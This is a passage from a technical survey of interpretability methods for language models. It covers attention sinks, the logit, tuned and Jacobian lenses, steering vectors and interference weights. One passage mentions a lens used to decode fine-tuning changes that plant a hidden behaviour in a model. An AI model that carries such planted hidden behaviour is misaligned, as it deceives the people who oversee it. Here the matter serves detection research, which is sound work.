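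GPT-2 Medium became overconfident without normalisation. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its predicted probabilities matched its accuracy less well. The inactive confidence neurons explain only part of the change. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the three strongest confidence neurons in the GPT-2 Small that had kept normalisation, its entropy matched that of the version without normalisation, but the losses still differed by about 0.06.

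### Signals for later layers

A component can also write information for later layers along directions that the unembedding barely reads. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) looked for such signals in LLaMA2 models. He calls the weakest 5% of the unembedding's directions "dark", by analogy with dark matter. In the 13-billion-parameter model, these are 256 of 5,120 dimensions.

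Cancedda removed different sets of directions from the output of one MLP layer at a time and measured the loss on 405 English prompts. For the MLP in layer 3 (counting from zero), the loss stayed high even when the output kept the 95% of directions that aren't dark, and recovered only when the dark ones, which the unembedding barely reads, were restored. This implies that the dark signals in that layer's output aren't just noise.

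Attention sinks explain this. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to read must still attend somewhere, often to the first token. In LLaMA2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 writes a vector with a very large norm at that token, almost entirely in directions the unembedding barely reads. This vector causes later heads to attend there. It stays in the residual stream until the last few layers, where other components remove it.

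Direct logit attribution would miss this MLP's role because it covers only what components write at the position where the model makes its prediction, and this MLP writes its vector at the first token. Projecting the vector onto the vocabulary would not help much either, because it lies in the directions that affect the logits least. The MLP matters because it changes where later heads attend, so a researcher would have to project its output onto the directions those heads' keys read.

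To check that the dark signals serve this purpose, Cancedda swapped them between texts at the same layer and position. This disturbs every token except the first, whose stream is the same in every text. The dark directions then mattered no more than others. When Cancedda instead removed the dark signals from the first token alone, the large increase in loss returned.

Much of the rest of the stream mattered less. When Cancedda kept the dark directions and removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12, chosen from the next weakest, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74. How strongly the unembedding reads a direction is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

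Results from GPT-2 complicate this account of sinks. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's residual-stream vector is almost ten times as long as those of other tokens, but in the version without normalisation the lengths are similar. Yet the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45% when Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation. An unusually long vector is therefore not necessary for most sinks, at least in a model that has had time to adapt. Besides absorbing spare attention, sinks may mark groups of tokens with a common direction, as *Attention Sinks* (2025) reports. Later layers could read this direction even if it doesn't appear in the vocabulary projection.

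## Representations that change between layers

Attention sinks depend on signals in directions that barely affect the unembedding's output. Information about the next token can also lie along such directions, sometimes for most of a model's depth, until a late layer rewrites it in a form that does affect the output. A vocabulary projection taken before that layer may give unrelated tokens, even though the information is present.

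### The assumption of shared coordinates

The logit lens relies on a direction meaning the same thing at every layer. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that the architecture doesn't require this. Each layer can store a concept along whatever direction works for the layers that read it next, and only the last layers have to use directions that match the unembedding.

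The residual connection carries every vector forward unchanged, but what a direction represents can change between layers. A later component can read a vector, write the same information along a new direction, and erase the old copy. Suppose an early component in the invented network writes $(0,1,0)$, and component B has no threshold. The early component's projection onto token T is 0, but B then reads 1 and writes $(3,0,0)$, which raises T's score by 3. The projection leaves out this indirect effect.

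### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, looked for changes in representation between the layers of Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrix of the residual stream at each layer. This matrix records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The further apart two layers were, the less similar their matrices. Two entries with very large variance, which appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison, but similarity still fell with distance after the researchers removed them. The last layer's matrix often differed sharply from those just before it.

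Covariance is an indirect measure of drift, because it also changes when later layers add information without moving the old information. The logit lens's failures on particular models are more direct evidence. On a passage about the transformer architecture, the lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

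The lens also favoured some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many positions and compared them with the model's own average predictions. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a model 75 times as large, differ by 0.0068 bits. This may be because the output of later layers has a non-zero average, which acts as a constant for the rest of the model but is left out by the logit lens.

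The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned map for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average output of the later layers, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates the layer's directions into those of the last layer. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_{\text{final}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{lens}}\right)\right],$$

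where the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the lens's prediction is from the model's final prediction. The target is the model's own output and not the correct next token, so the maps have no incentive to learn facts that the model doesn't know. They start as the identity, which makes the untrained tuned lens the same as the logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

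The trained maps predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model family tested, up to 20 billion parameters, and were much less biased. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too. The loss from moving it to another layer was larger when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between similarity and loss.

A trained readout can rely on information that the model ignores, so Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests. In one, they found the directions whose removal changed the tuned lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the model's residual stream and measured the change in its final prediction. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction that substantially affected the lens's output also affected the model's.

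In the second test, the researchers replaced the stream's content along the lens's ten most important directions with content from another text, then compared how the lens's prediction and the model's prediction changed. In Pythia 160M, the changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

Both tests evaluate the lens against the model's final prediction. They support using the lens to estimate what the model will predict from a layer's state, but they don't establish that a reading describes what the model has computed by that layer.

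### Reading ahead to the answer

Suppose a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. A middle layer may have computed "heart", and a later layer may then compute "four". Because "four" is easy to predict from a state that contains both "heart" and "number of chambers", a map trained on final predictions lowers its loss by turning that state into "four" before the model has computed it. A researcher looking for the intermediate step then sees "four" instead of "heart".

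A trained map can also rely on entries of the state that don't affect the final score. In the invented network with no threshold on B, let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be the entries of the stream before B. T's final score is $x_1 + 3x_2$. If $x_3$ equals $x_2$ on all the training text, then $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ predicts the score just as well there. Raising $x_3$ alone by 1 would raise this readout by 1 point without changing T's real score.

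*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that on prompts that need an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to skip that step and show the output. Gurnee and colleagues considered it less useful than the plain logit lens for inspecting internal computation. They proposed a readout that measures how the output responds to a change in the state, instead of learning what the state predicts.

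### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. It records how much each entry of one vector changes per unit of change in each entry of another. The Jacobian lens uses the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to an earlier one:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average covers every starting position $t$, every position $t'$ at or after it, and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one matrix per layer, which replaces all the later layers:

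$$\text{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\text{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens.

The residual connection explains why the logit lens is a special case. The final state is the current state plus what later layers add, so at a single position

$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \frac{\partial(\text{later outputs})}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

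The logit lens keeps the identity and drops the second term, which contains the indirect routes. The Jacobian lens keeps both terms and also includes effects that attention carries to later positions. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the method's software sums over the later positions instead of averaging them, and that it skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, where attention sinks make the residual stream unusual. For prompts of equal length, summing and averaging differ only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes.

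In the invented network, suppose B has no threshold but passes its signal on in only half of all contexts. When it does, T's score rises by 3 for each unit along $(0,1,0)$, and otherwise by 0. The averaged matrix is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1.5 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

so a component that writes $(0,1,0)$ gets a reading of 1.5 for T, where the logit lens gives 0. The reading correctly reports that the component tends to promote T. However, its effect on any one prompt is 3 or 0, and never 1.5.

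Attribution patching uses the same kind of derivative, but computes it on the prompt under study. Gurnee and colleagues average the derivative over prompts because a derivative from one prompt mixes a direction's general effect with its effect specific to that prompt. At each layer $\ell$, the average gives every token a read direction, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. Projecting a component's output onto that row estimates the component's typical total effect on the token, to the extent that the later layers respond linearly.

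### Readings and interventions

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate $3^2-2$ mentally while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it switched to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

To test whether the model uses these directions, they asked it to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens output just before the answer. When they swapped the stream's content along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely outputs in 88% of trials.

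Some success is built into this test because the lens defines its directions by their effect on output tokens. In a more informative comparison, the researchers estimated each concept's vector separately, from the residual stream just before the model answers a request such as "Tell me about" the concept. They split this vector into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder, and rescaled the parts to the same size before exchanging them.

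| Part exchanged | Share of the concept vector's variance | New word among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of lens directions | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

Most of what distinguishes a concept's vector therefore has little influence on whether the model names that concept, though it may influence other things. In another test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict the word, the model chose "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear in the lens at any position. "Adjective" was among the lens's top tokens at three positions in the same passage when the model was asked for the word's part of speech instead. The model used the grammatical property in both cases, so a property's absence from the lens is not evidence that the model isn't using it.

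The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. At some earlier layers, only the Jacobian lens gives interpretable tokens, though in roughly the first third of the layers its readings are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues still describe the logit lens as quite useful in practice, and found that it captures much of the same structure less reliably. Their general findings held when they froze the attention patterns while computing derivatives, or counted only effects on the current token.

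The lens also has only one direction per vocabulary token, so it can't show a word made of several tokens. When a model's reasoning involved blackmail, the lens gave "black", and for "photosynthesis" it gave "phot". The template lens is meant to address this. It averages the residual stream just before each of about 12,700 common words and derives a direction that separates that word's contexts from the rest. Its success was roughly constant for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens's fell sharply. But like the tuned lens, the template lens is fitted to what comes next, and it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

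In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) provide a small outside test of the difference between what can be decoded from a model and what the model uses. They studied Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, on prompts whose false statements led it to give wrong answers. A classifier trained on the residual stream at layer 10 recognised truth with 77% accuracy, but removing the classifier's direction restored none of the correct answers. Removing the false answer's Jacobian lens direction restored 11 of 25, while removing a random direction restored none.

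The comparison confirms that a classifier can decode something from a direction the model does not depend on. It is weaker evidence about which readout is better, because the classifier decoded truth in general at an early layer, while the lens direction represented one false word at layers 19 to 29. Davide and Collovà report that directions taken straight from the unembedding also worked at those later layers.

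### What the average keeps

A derivative averaged over contexts may not resemble the derivative in any real context. Two papers from 2026 give different accounts of what the average measures.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, relate it to linear regression. Let $f$ be the function from a layer's state $h$ to the average of the present and later final states. If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, a result called Stein's lemma gives

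$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the linear prediction of $f(h)$ from $h$ that minimizes squared error. Under this assumption, averaging derivatives and fitting a linear predictor give the same matrix, so the Jacobian lens and a trained readout would not differ.

The equality is unlikely to hold in a real transformer. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few activations orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The final state also depends on the streams at other positions, which are correlated with the one being read. A regression attributes effects from the other positions to the current one, while a derivative does not. The result also doesn't cover the example with $x_2$ and $x_3$, because the covariance matrix has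 no inverse when one entry always equals another.

Yan and colleagues themselves treat departures from the assumption as a source of error. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from non-Gaussian states and from replacing a nonlinear function with a linear one both grow with distance from the output. They offer this as the reason the lens fails in early layers.

They also found that a small share of the position pairs in the average accounts for most of the total squared size of the derivatives. Some of these pairs join a position to itself or a close neighbour, and others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. Computing the lens from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest derivatives made it better at reading out correct intermediate concepts.

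Ostrow and colleagues explain which directions survive the average. For a direction $v$ of length one, they split the size of the averaged response into three factors:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

Here $a$ is the average size of the response to a small push along $v$. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is high if the response is the same at successive later tokens, and $\rho_c$ is high if it is the same in different contexts. The lens therefore favours directions with large and consistent effects, and can miss a direction whose effect is large but changes with the context.

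The invented network has a single token position, so only $a$ and $\rho_c$ matter. The first row below repeats the case where B passes its signal in half of contexts. In the second row, B passes the signal in half of contexts and reverses it in the other half, so one unit along $(0,1,0)$ changes T's score by 3 or −3.

| B in the other half of contexts | Average size of response | Consistency across contexts | Reading for T |
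|---|---|---|---|
| Writes nothing | 2.08 | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| Writes the negative | 3.16 | 0.32 | 0 |

The direction in the second row changes T's score by 3 points in every context, but the lens gives it a reading of zero.

The same theory implies that the strength of a direction in the averaged matrix does not indicate how much of the stream's variance lies along it, which fits the small share in the concept-vector experiment. Ostrow and colleagues checked their predictions on an optimal statistical filter and a small transformer, both tracking hidden states that move around a ring. They also propose lenses that weight later positions by a wave of a chosen frequency, which pick up effects that alternate from token to token, but they demonstrate these lenses only on the ring task.

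### Other ways around the shared coordinates

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++ lens averages the derivatives differently. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the derivatives within each one, and combines the eight resulting matrices with weights that can be negative. It sets these weights using labelled tasks with a known intermediate step, such as "heart" in the question about chambers. It also modifies the backward pass to reduce the noise that builds up through normalisations and gated neurons. The result is still one matrix per layer and takes no more compute to apply.

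Fitting the weights on labelled tasks brings back some of the risk of a trained readout, although eight numbers per layer allow much less freedom than a full matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the J++ lens on a different task, decoding the weight changes that plant a hidden behaviour in Qwen3.5-4B. It ranked a word that names the behaviour higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens usually improved the ranking within single layers, but it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so the ranking combined over layers rarely improved.

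Another approach compares vectors with other intermediate vectors instead of the output vocabulary. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) applied this to models that convert pieces of an image into vectors and feed them to a language model. They ran about three million captions through the language model, stored its intermediate vectors for every word, and found the stored vectors closest to each image vector. Across 15 models, a GPT-5 judge found 68% of image vectors interpretable this way, compared with 24% for the logit lens.

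The nearest matches for image vectors in early layers were often text vectors from layers 8 to 16. Comparing an early vector only with the input embeddings or the output unembedding would miss those matches. But similarity is not a causal measure, so it doesn't show that later layers treat the image vector as they would the matching word.

### Vectors that steer without being readable

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested whether steering at a layer can produce an answer that a lens doesn't find there. Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Nadaf made each steering vector, called a function vector, by averaging the stream over 15 prompts with worked examples of a task and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the stream on a new prompt makes the model attempt the task.

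The study covered 12 tasks, such as giving a country's capital or a verb's past tense, in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the capitals task in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 reached 88.0% accuracy. Without steering, the logit lens had the right answer among its top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time at any layer, and a tuned lens also gave 5.6%. Across all models, there were 14 cases where steering worked but the logit lens could not decode the answer. The tuned lens also failed in 13 of them.

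Nadaf concludes that changes of coordinates do not explain the gap, but the test can't establish this because its tuned lens, unlike the one Belrose and colleagues designed, only rescales and shifts each entry of the stream separately. It is also trained to match the final state by squared error instead of the final prediction. Such a map can't move information between entries. In the invented network it could turn $(0,1,0)$ into $(0,5,0)$, but T's score would still not depend on the second entry. A small neural network trained as a decoder can combine entries, and it recovered the answer in five of the ten cases in the study's main comparison.

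Steering was also scored more leniently than the lens. It counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens had to give the answer as the very next token. The 0.056 comes from layer 32, the model's last, where the logit lens should reproduce the model's own next-token prediction. The low score therefore suggests that the unsteered model was not about to give the answer, and not only that the lens missed it. After steering, the lens score on this task was still only 0.078, so part of the gap between the two accuracies may come from the difference in scoring.

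The projections of the function vectors themselves are easier to interpret. Even for tasks where steering accuracy exceeded 0.90, the 50 highest-scoring tokens were mostly fragments unrelated to any correct answer. Nadaf infers that a function vector encodes an instruction that later layers carry out, which fits the finding that these vectors worked best in early layers. A Jacobian lens might not reveal the answer either, because it averages over contexts. A vector for "give the capital" promotes "Paris" after one country and "Rome" after another, so the average would spread its effect over many tokens.

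*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Billa measured how often the logit lens's top token was the correct answer at each layer. Over 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, the highest accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how far steering could raise the target token's probability. The result held in five models.

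Part of this correlation comes from concepts on which both the lens and steering fail. Among concepts with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two smaller models and 0.84 or more in three others. In one exception, the lens identified odd and even numbers with an accuracy of 0.27, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.003 because the steering vector did not point towards the word "odd".

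Billa also used each of the two lenses to choose a layer for steering in Gemma-2-2B, taking the layer where that lens was most accurate. The tuned lens in this test used trained maps of the original kind. The table shows the steering effect at the chosen layer as a share of the effect at the best layer.

| Prompts | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
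| Sequences | 100% | 47% |
| Word changes | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

In four of the five sets, the logit lens gave a better choice of layer than the tuned lens. The tuned lens can detect an upcoming answer before the answer is encoded along directions that the unembedding decodes, and adding a vector taken from that stage may have little effect. The logit lens works better here because it doesn't detect the answer that early.

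The two studies' measurements are compatible because they steer with different kinds of vector. Billa takes the average stream over prompts with one chosen answer, such as "Spanish", and subtracts the average over prompts with other answers. This vector pushes towards a fixed token, which it can do directly through the unembedding. Nadaf's vectors have to work through later layers, because the right token depends on the input. The studies also agree on most ordinary cases, since both the lens and steering succeeded in 58 of Nadaf's 72 combinations of task and model.

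The two conclusions do conflict if either is applied to the other kind of vector. Under Billa's guidelines, steering should have a negligible effect when the lens's accuracy stays below 0.05. On Nadaf's capitals task, accuracy was at most 0.056 even when a match with any of the top ten tokens counted as correct, yet steering worked well. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the difference. Building both kinds of vector for the same questions about capitals would test whether the direct route explains it, but neither study did this.

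## Large connections between features that do not matter

Even when two layers use the same coordinates, one component's write direction can project strongly onto a read direction that serves an unrelated purpose. A model can't avoid this if it represents more features than its residual stream has dimensions. Some of its largest virtual weights may therefore never affect the output on real text, or may only make the predictions worse.

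### Why unrelated features overlap

The unembedding alone usually has many more read directions than the stream has dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. For any $n$ directions of length one in $d$ dimensions, with $n$ greater than $d$, the average squared dot product between two different directions is at least

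$$\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}.$$

Three directions in a plane give 1/4, which corresponds to a dot product of 0.5 or −0.5. For Llama's tokens, the same calculation gives a small typical dot product, about 0.015. This is a lower limit on an average, and individual pairs can overlap much more.

We can see the effect in the invented network by adding a feature C in the same layer as component B. C reads along $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and has a threshold of 2.5. The read directions of C, B and token T lie in one plane, so they can't all be perpendicular to one another. Component A still writes $(2,1,0)$.

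| Later component | A's projection | Threshold | Activation from A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

A contributes twice as much to C as to B, but A alone never activates C. Ranking A's connections by size would put C first.

Suppose C responds to another early feature, D, which writes $(5,0,0)$ and so gives C an input of 3. If A and D are never active together, the connection from A to C has no effect. If they are sometimes active together, A raises C's activation from 0.5 to 2.5 in those cases.

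Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, make a similar point about pairs of features in a sparse autoencoder. They define the effective interference between features $i$ and $j$ as

$$I_{ij} = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij},$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the dot product of the features' write directions, $\pi_{ij}$ is how often both are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average product of their activations when they are. In some autoencoder designs, training pushes features that are active together towards perpendicular directions and leaves other pairs overlapping. A large overlap may then be a sign that two features rarely meet. Overlap can also be useful: Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, study correlated features, whose overlap can reinforce a signal instead of adding noise to it.

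### A toy model with a known circuit

Nobody knows in advance which connections in a language model belong to a real circuit, so Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks on tasks where they did know. They describe their paper, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, as an informal note and ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

Their simplest network has to copy 100 features, each active 2% of the time, through a stream of width 20:

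$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The virtual weights between input and output features are the entries of $U = W^\top W$. For copying, the ideal $U$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but the narrow stream limits its rank to 20. To make every off-diagonal weight zero, the network would have to leave out at least 80 of the features. It instead represents more than 20, which creates interference weights, connections irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour.

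Olah and colleagues trained the network twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, but the interference weights were unrelated between runs. They also tried two sets of 100 features that never occur together. The weights between the sets varied more than the weights within each set, and some were very large and negative. In this simple case, some of the strongest connections can be between features that do not occur together.

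A second network has a more realistic task, in which real and interference weights overlap in size. It learns to reproduce

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v)$$

for 128 features passing through 16 dimensions. The matrix $A$ is the known circuit. It joins features only within eight groups of 16, and only about a tenth of the possible connections within each group exist, so roughly 200 of the 16,384 entries are nonzero.

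Olah and colleagues consider two main definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight and its ideal value, which is the value it would have if the weights between features didn't have to pass through a narrow stream. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a weight's ideal value is 0.8 and its observed value is 0.5. Under the first definition, the weight includes an interference of −0.3, but under the second it is entirely real if removing it raises the loss. Both definitions take a lot of compute to apply to a large model, since ten million features have about $10^{14}$ possible pairs.

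### Weighting connections by coactivation

A cheaper approach is to ask how often two features are active together. Let $V_{st}$ be the virtual weight from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$, and let $a_s$ and $a_t$ be their activations. The expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, is

$$V_{st}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\right]V_{st}.$$

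The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the source's average contribution to the target along the residual stream, counting only tokens where the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues add a target-weighted version, TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

The score gives more weight to tokens where the target feature is strongly active, because weak activations often have no clear meaning. Dividing by the target's average activation also stops common targets from scoring highly just because they are common.

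Suppose that in the invented network, A is active on 10 of 100 tokens and D on 5, each with activation 1. The table compares a text where A and D are never active on the same token with one where they are both active on exactly one token.

| Connection | Virtual weight | ERA, no overlap | TWERA, no overlap | ERA, one shared token | TWERA, one shared token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
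| A to C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.11 |
| D to C | 3 | 0.15 | 3 | 0.15 | 3 |

Both measures remove the unused connection. But after one shared token, TWERA ranks A's connection to C above its connection to B, because C is five times as active on that token as on other tokens. Neither measure shows whether the extra activation improves the model's predictions.

Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on a feature that promotes names of games in their 18-layer model. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connected it to features with no obvious relation to games. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

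They then examined 1,000 features of the same model on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. This suggests that those connections do not matter, but it is not conclusive, because the sample may have missed the texts where they do. Never being active together is even weaker evidence against large negative weights, since a negative weight may be keeping its target inactive.

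Narrowing the set of features reduced interference in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The narrowed set contained only features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. Features for one of the numbers fed features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and these fed features for the answer. The method worked without weighting by coactivation, but it requires choosing a narrow task in advance.

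Ameisen and colleagues found that TWERA gives large values to some tiny virtual weights because the features they connect are so often active together. The measure therefore does more than remove interference. It also handles inhibition poorly. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that TWERA values depend on the dataset used to compute the coactivation statistics, which weakens the case that they describe the model's weights.

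On their second toy network, Olah and colleagues compared four scores that take little compute: the weight itself, ERA, TWERA and the frequency of coactivation. They counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The scores looked much more promising when the team measured the share of the total loss effect that the selected weights covered, rather than the number of real weights found, because missing a weight with a tiny effect barely lowers that share.

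### Measuring every connection's effect on predictions

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for interference in a transformer trained on real text. The model has one layer, four attention heads, a residual stream of width 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation and no bias terms, so every virtual weight is a fixed product of matrices.

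They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all the connections between input tokens, positions, features and next-token scores. The expanded model has about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

| Connection | Virtual weights, millions |
|---|---|
| Input to score, directly | 21.0 |
| Input to feature, directly | 21.0 |
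| Feature to score | 16.8 |
| Input to score, through a head | 83.9 |
| Input to feature, through a head | 83.9 |
| Pair of inputs to a head's attention score | 104.9 |

"Input" here means one of the 4,096 tokens or one of 1,024 positions. The researchers add back the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder fails to reproduce, but do not score it.

They then measure two properties of a weight. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Effectiveness is the size of the weight's effect on the predicted probabilities, whether or not that effect is an improvement. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight:

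$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}_p(a)\right].$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to all the token scores, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its predicted probability $p$. Adding the same amount to every score gives a variance of zero, as it should.

For a weight $w$ that affects only token $j$, with source activation $s$, the formula becomes

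$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right].$$

Suppose the source has activation 1. A weight of 2 towards a token with probability 0.0001 scores 0.0002, while a weight of 0.5 towards a token with probability 0.3 scores about 0.026. The smaller weight is about 130 times as effective, because the larger one promotes a token whose probability other parts of the model have made very low.

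Helpfulness also has an exact formula for these weights:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\left[s w\,\mathbf{1}(j\text{ is correct}) + \log\left(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\right)\right].$$

For a positive weight, the first term lowers the loss by a large amount when token $j$ is correct, and the second raises it slightly every time the source is active. In the example, the weight of 2 raises the loss by about 0.00009 nats each time (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms). It lowers the loss by 2 nats when the token is correct, so the two effects balance if that happens about once in 23,000 occurrences. If the token never comes next, a positive weight only raises the loss.

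### The largest weight from "IN"

Turner and colleagues found such a weight while studying how the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", a word from a capitalised paper title. After "IN", the correct next token is "E". The token "IN" has a direct virtual weight to every possible next token, and the largest promotes "utions".

"Utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the loss worse whenever it has any effect. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible endings in capital letters.

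This example doesn't depend on the quality of the transcoder, because it involves only an input token and an output token. It is also a direct failure of the vocabulary projection, because unembedding the embedding of "IN" gives a ranked list of tokens whose top entry never followed "IN" in the model's training data.

### When size is a good guide, and when it isn't

Some large virtual weights do matter. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote a Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, which is helpful. Its strongest negative weights suppress tokens from European languages. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size gives nearly the same list.

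Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights promote fragments of Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these weights down the list. Some harmful weights still rank high among the helpful ones, because effectiveness measures only how much a weight changes the predictions.

One feature is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in blocks of code, but its largest positive direct inputs come from position numbers, which suggests that it responds to particular places in a text. The newline token has only a weak positive weight, and other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights.

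The position inputs are irrelevant because positions also reach the feature through the attention heads, where they have nearly the opposite effect. Across 271 text samples, each extra unit of direct position input went with about 0.99 units less through attention. The two inputs add up to a roughly constant amount, at most about 30% of the amount required to activate the feature.

The useful signal comes through attention from earlier code tokens such as "public" and ");". It reaches both newlines and other whitespace, but the negative direct weights cancel it on the other whitespace. The most effective and helpful direct weights came from whitespace and newline tokens, which pointed to this explanation. A list of the feature's largest direct inputs would have pointed to the positions instead.

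### How many connections the model needs

Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text to find out how much of the network is dispensable.

| Weights removed | Weights left, millions | Rise in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 | 0.070 |

The trained model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for uniform guessing. Removing 85% of the weights lost about 1.4% of this 4.94-nat improvement. Removing the smallest weights first did much worse at every level of removal. But performance suffered badly when only 1% of the weights remained, roughly the number of parameters in the original model.

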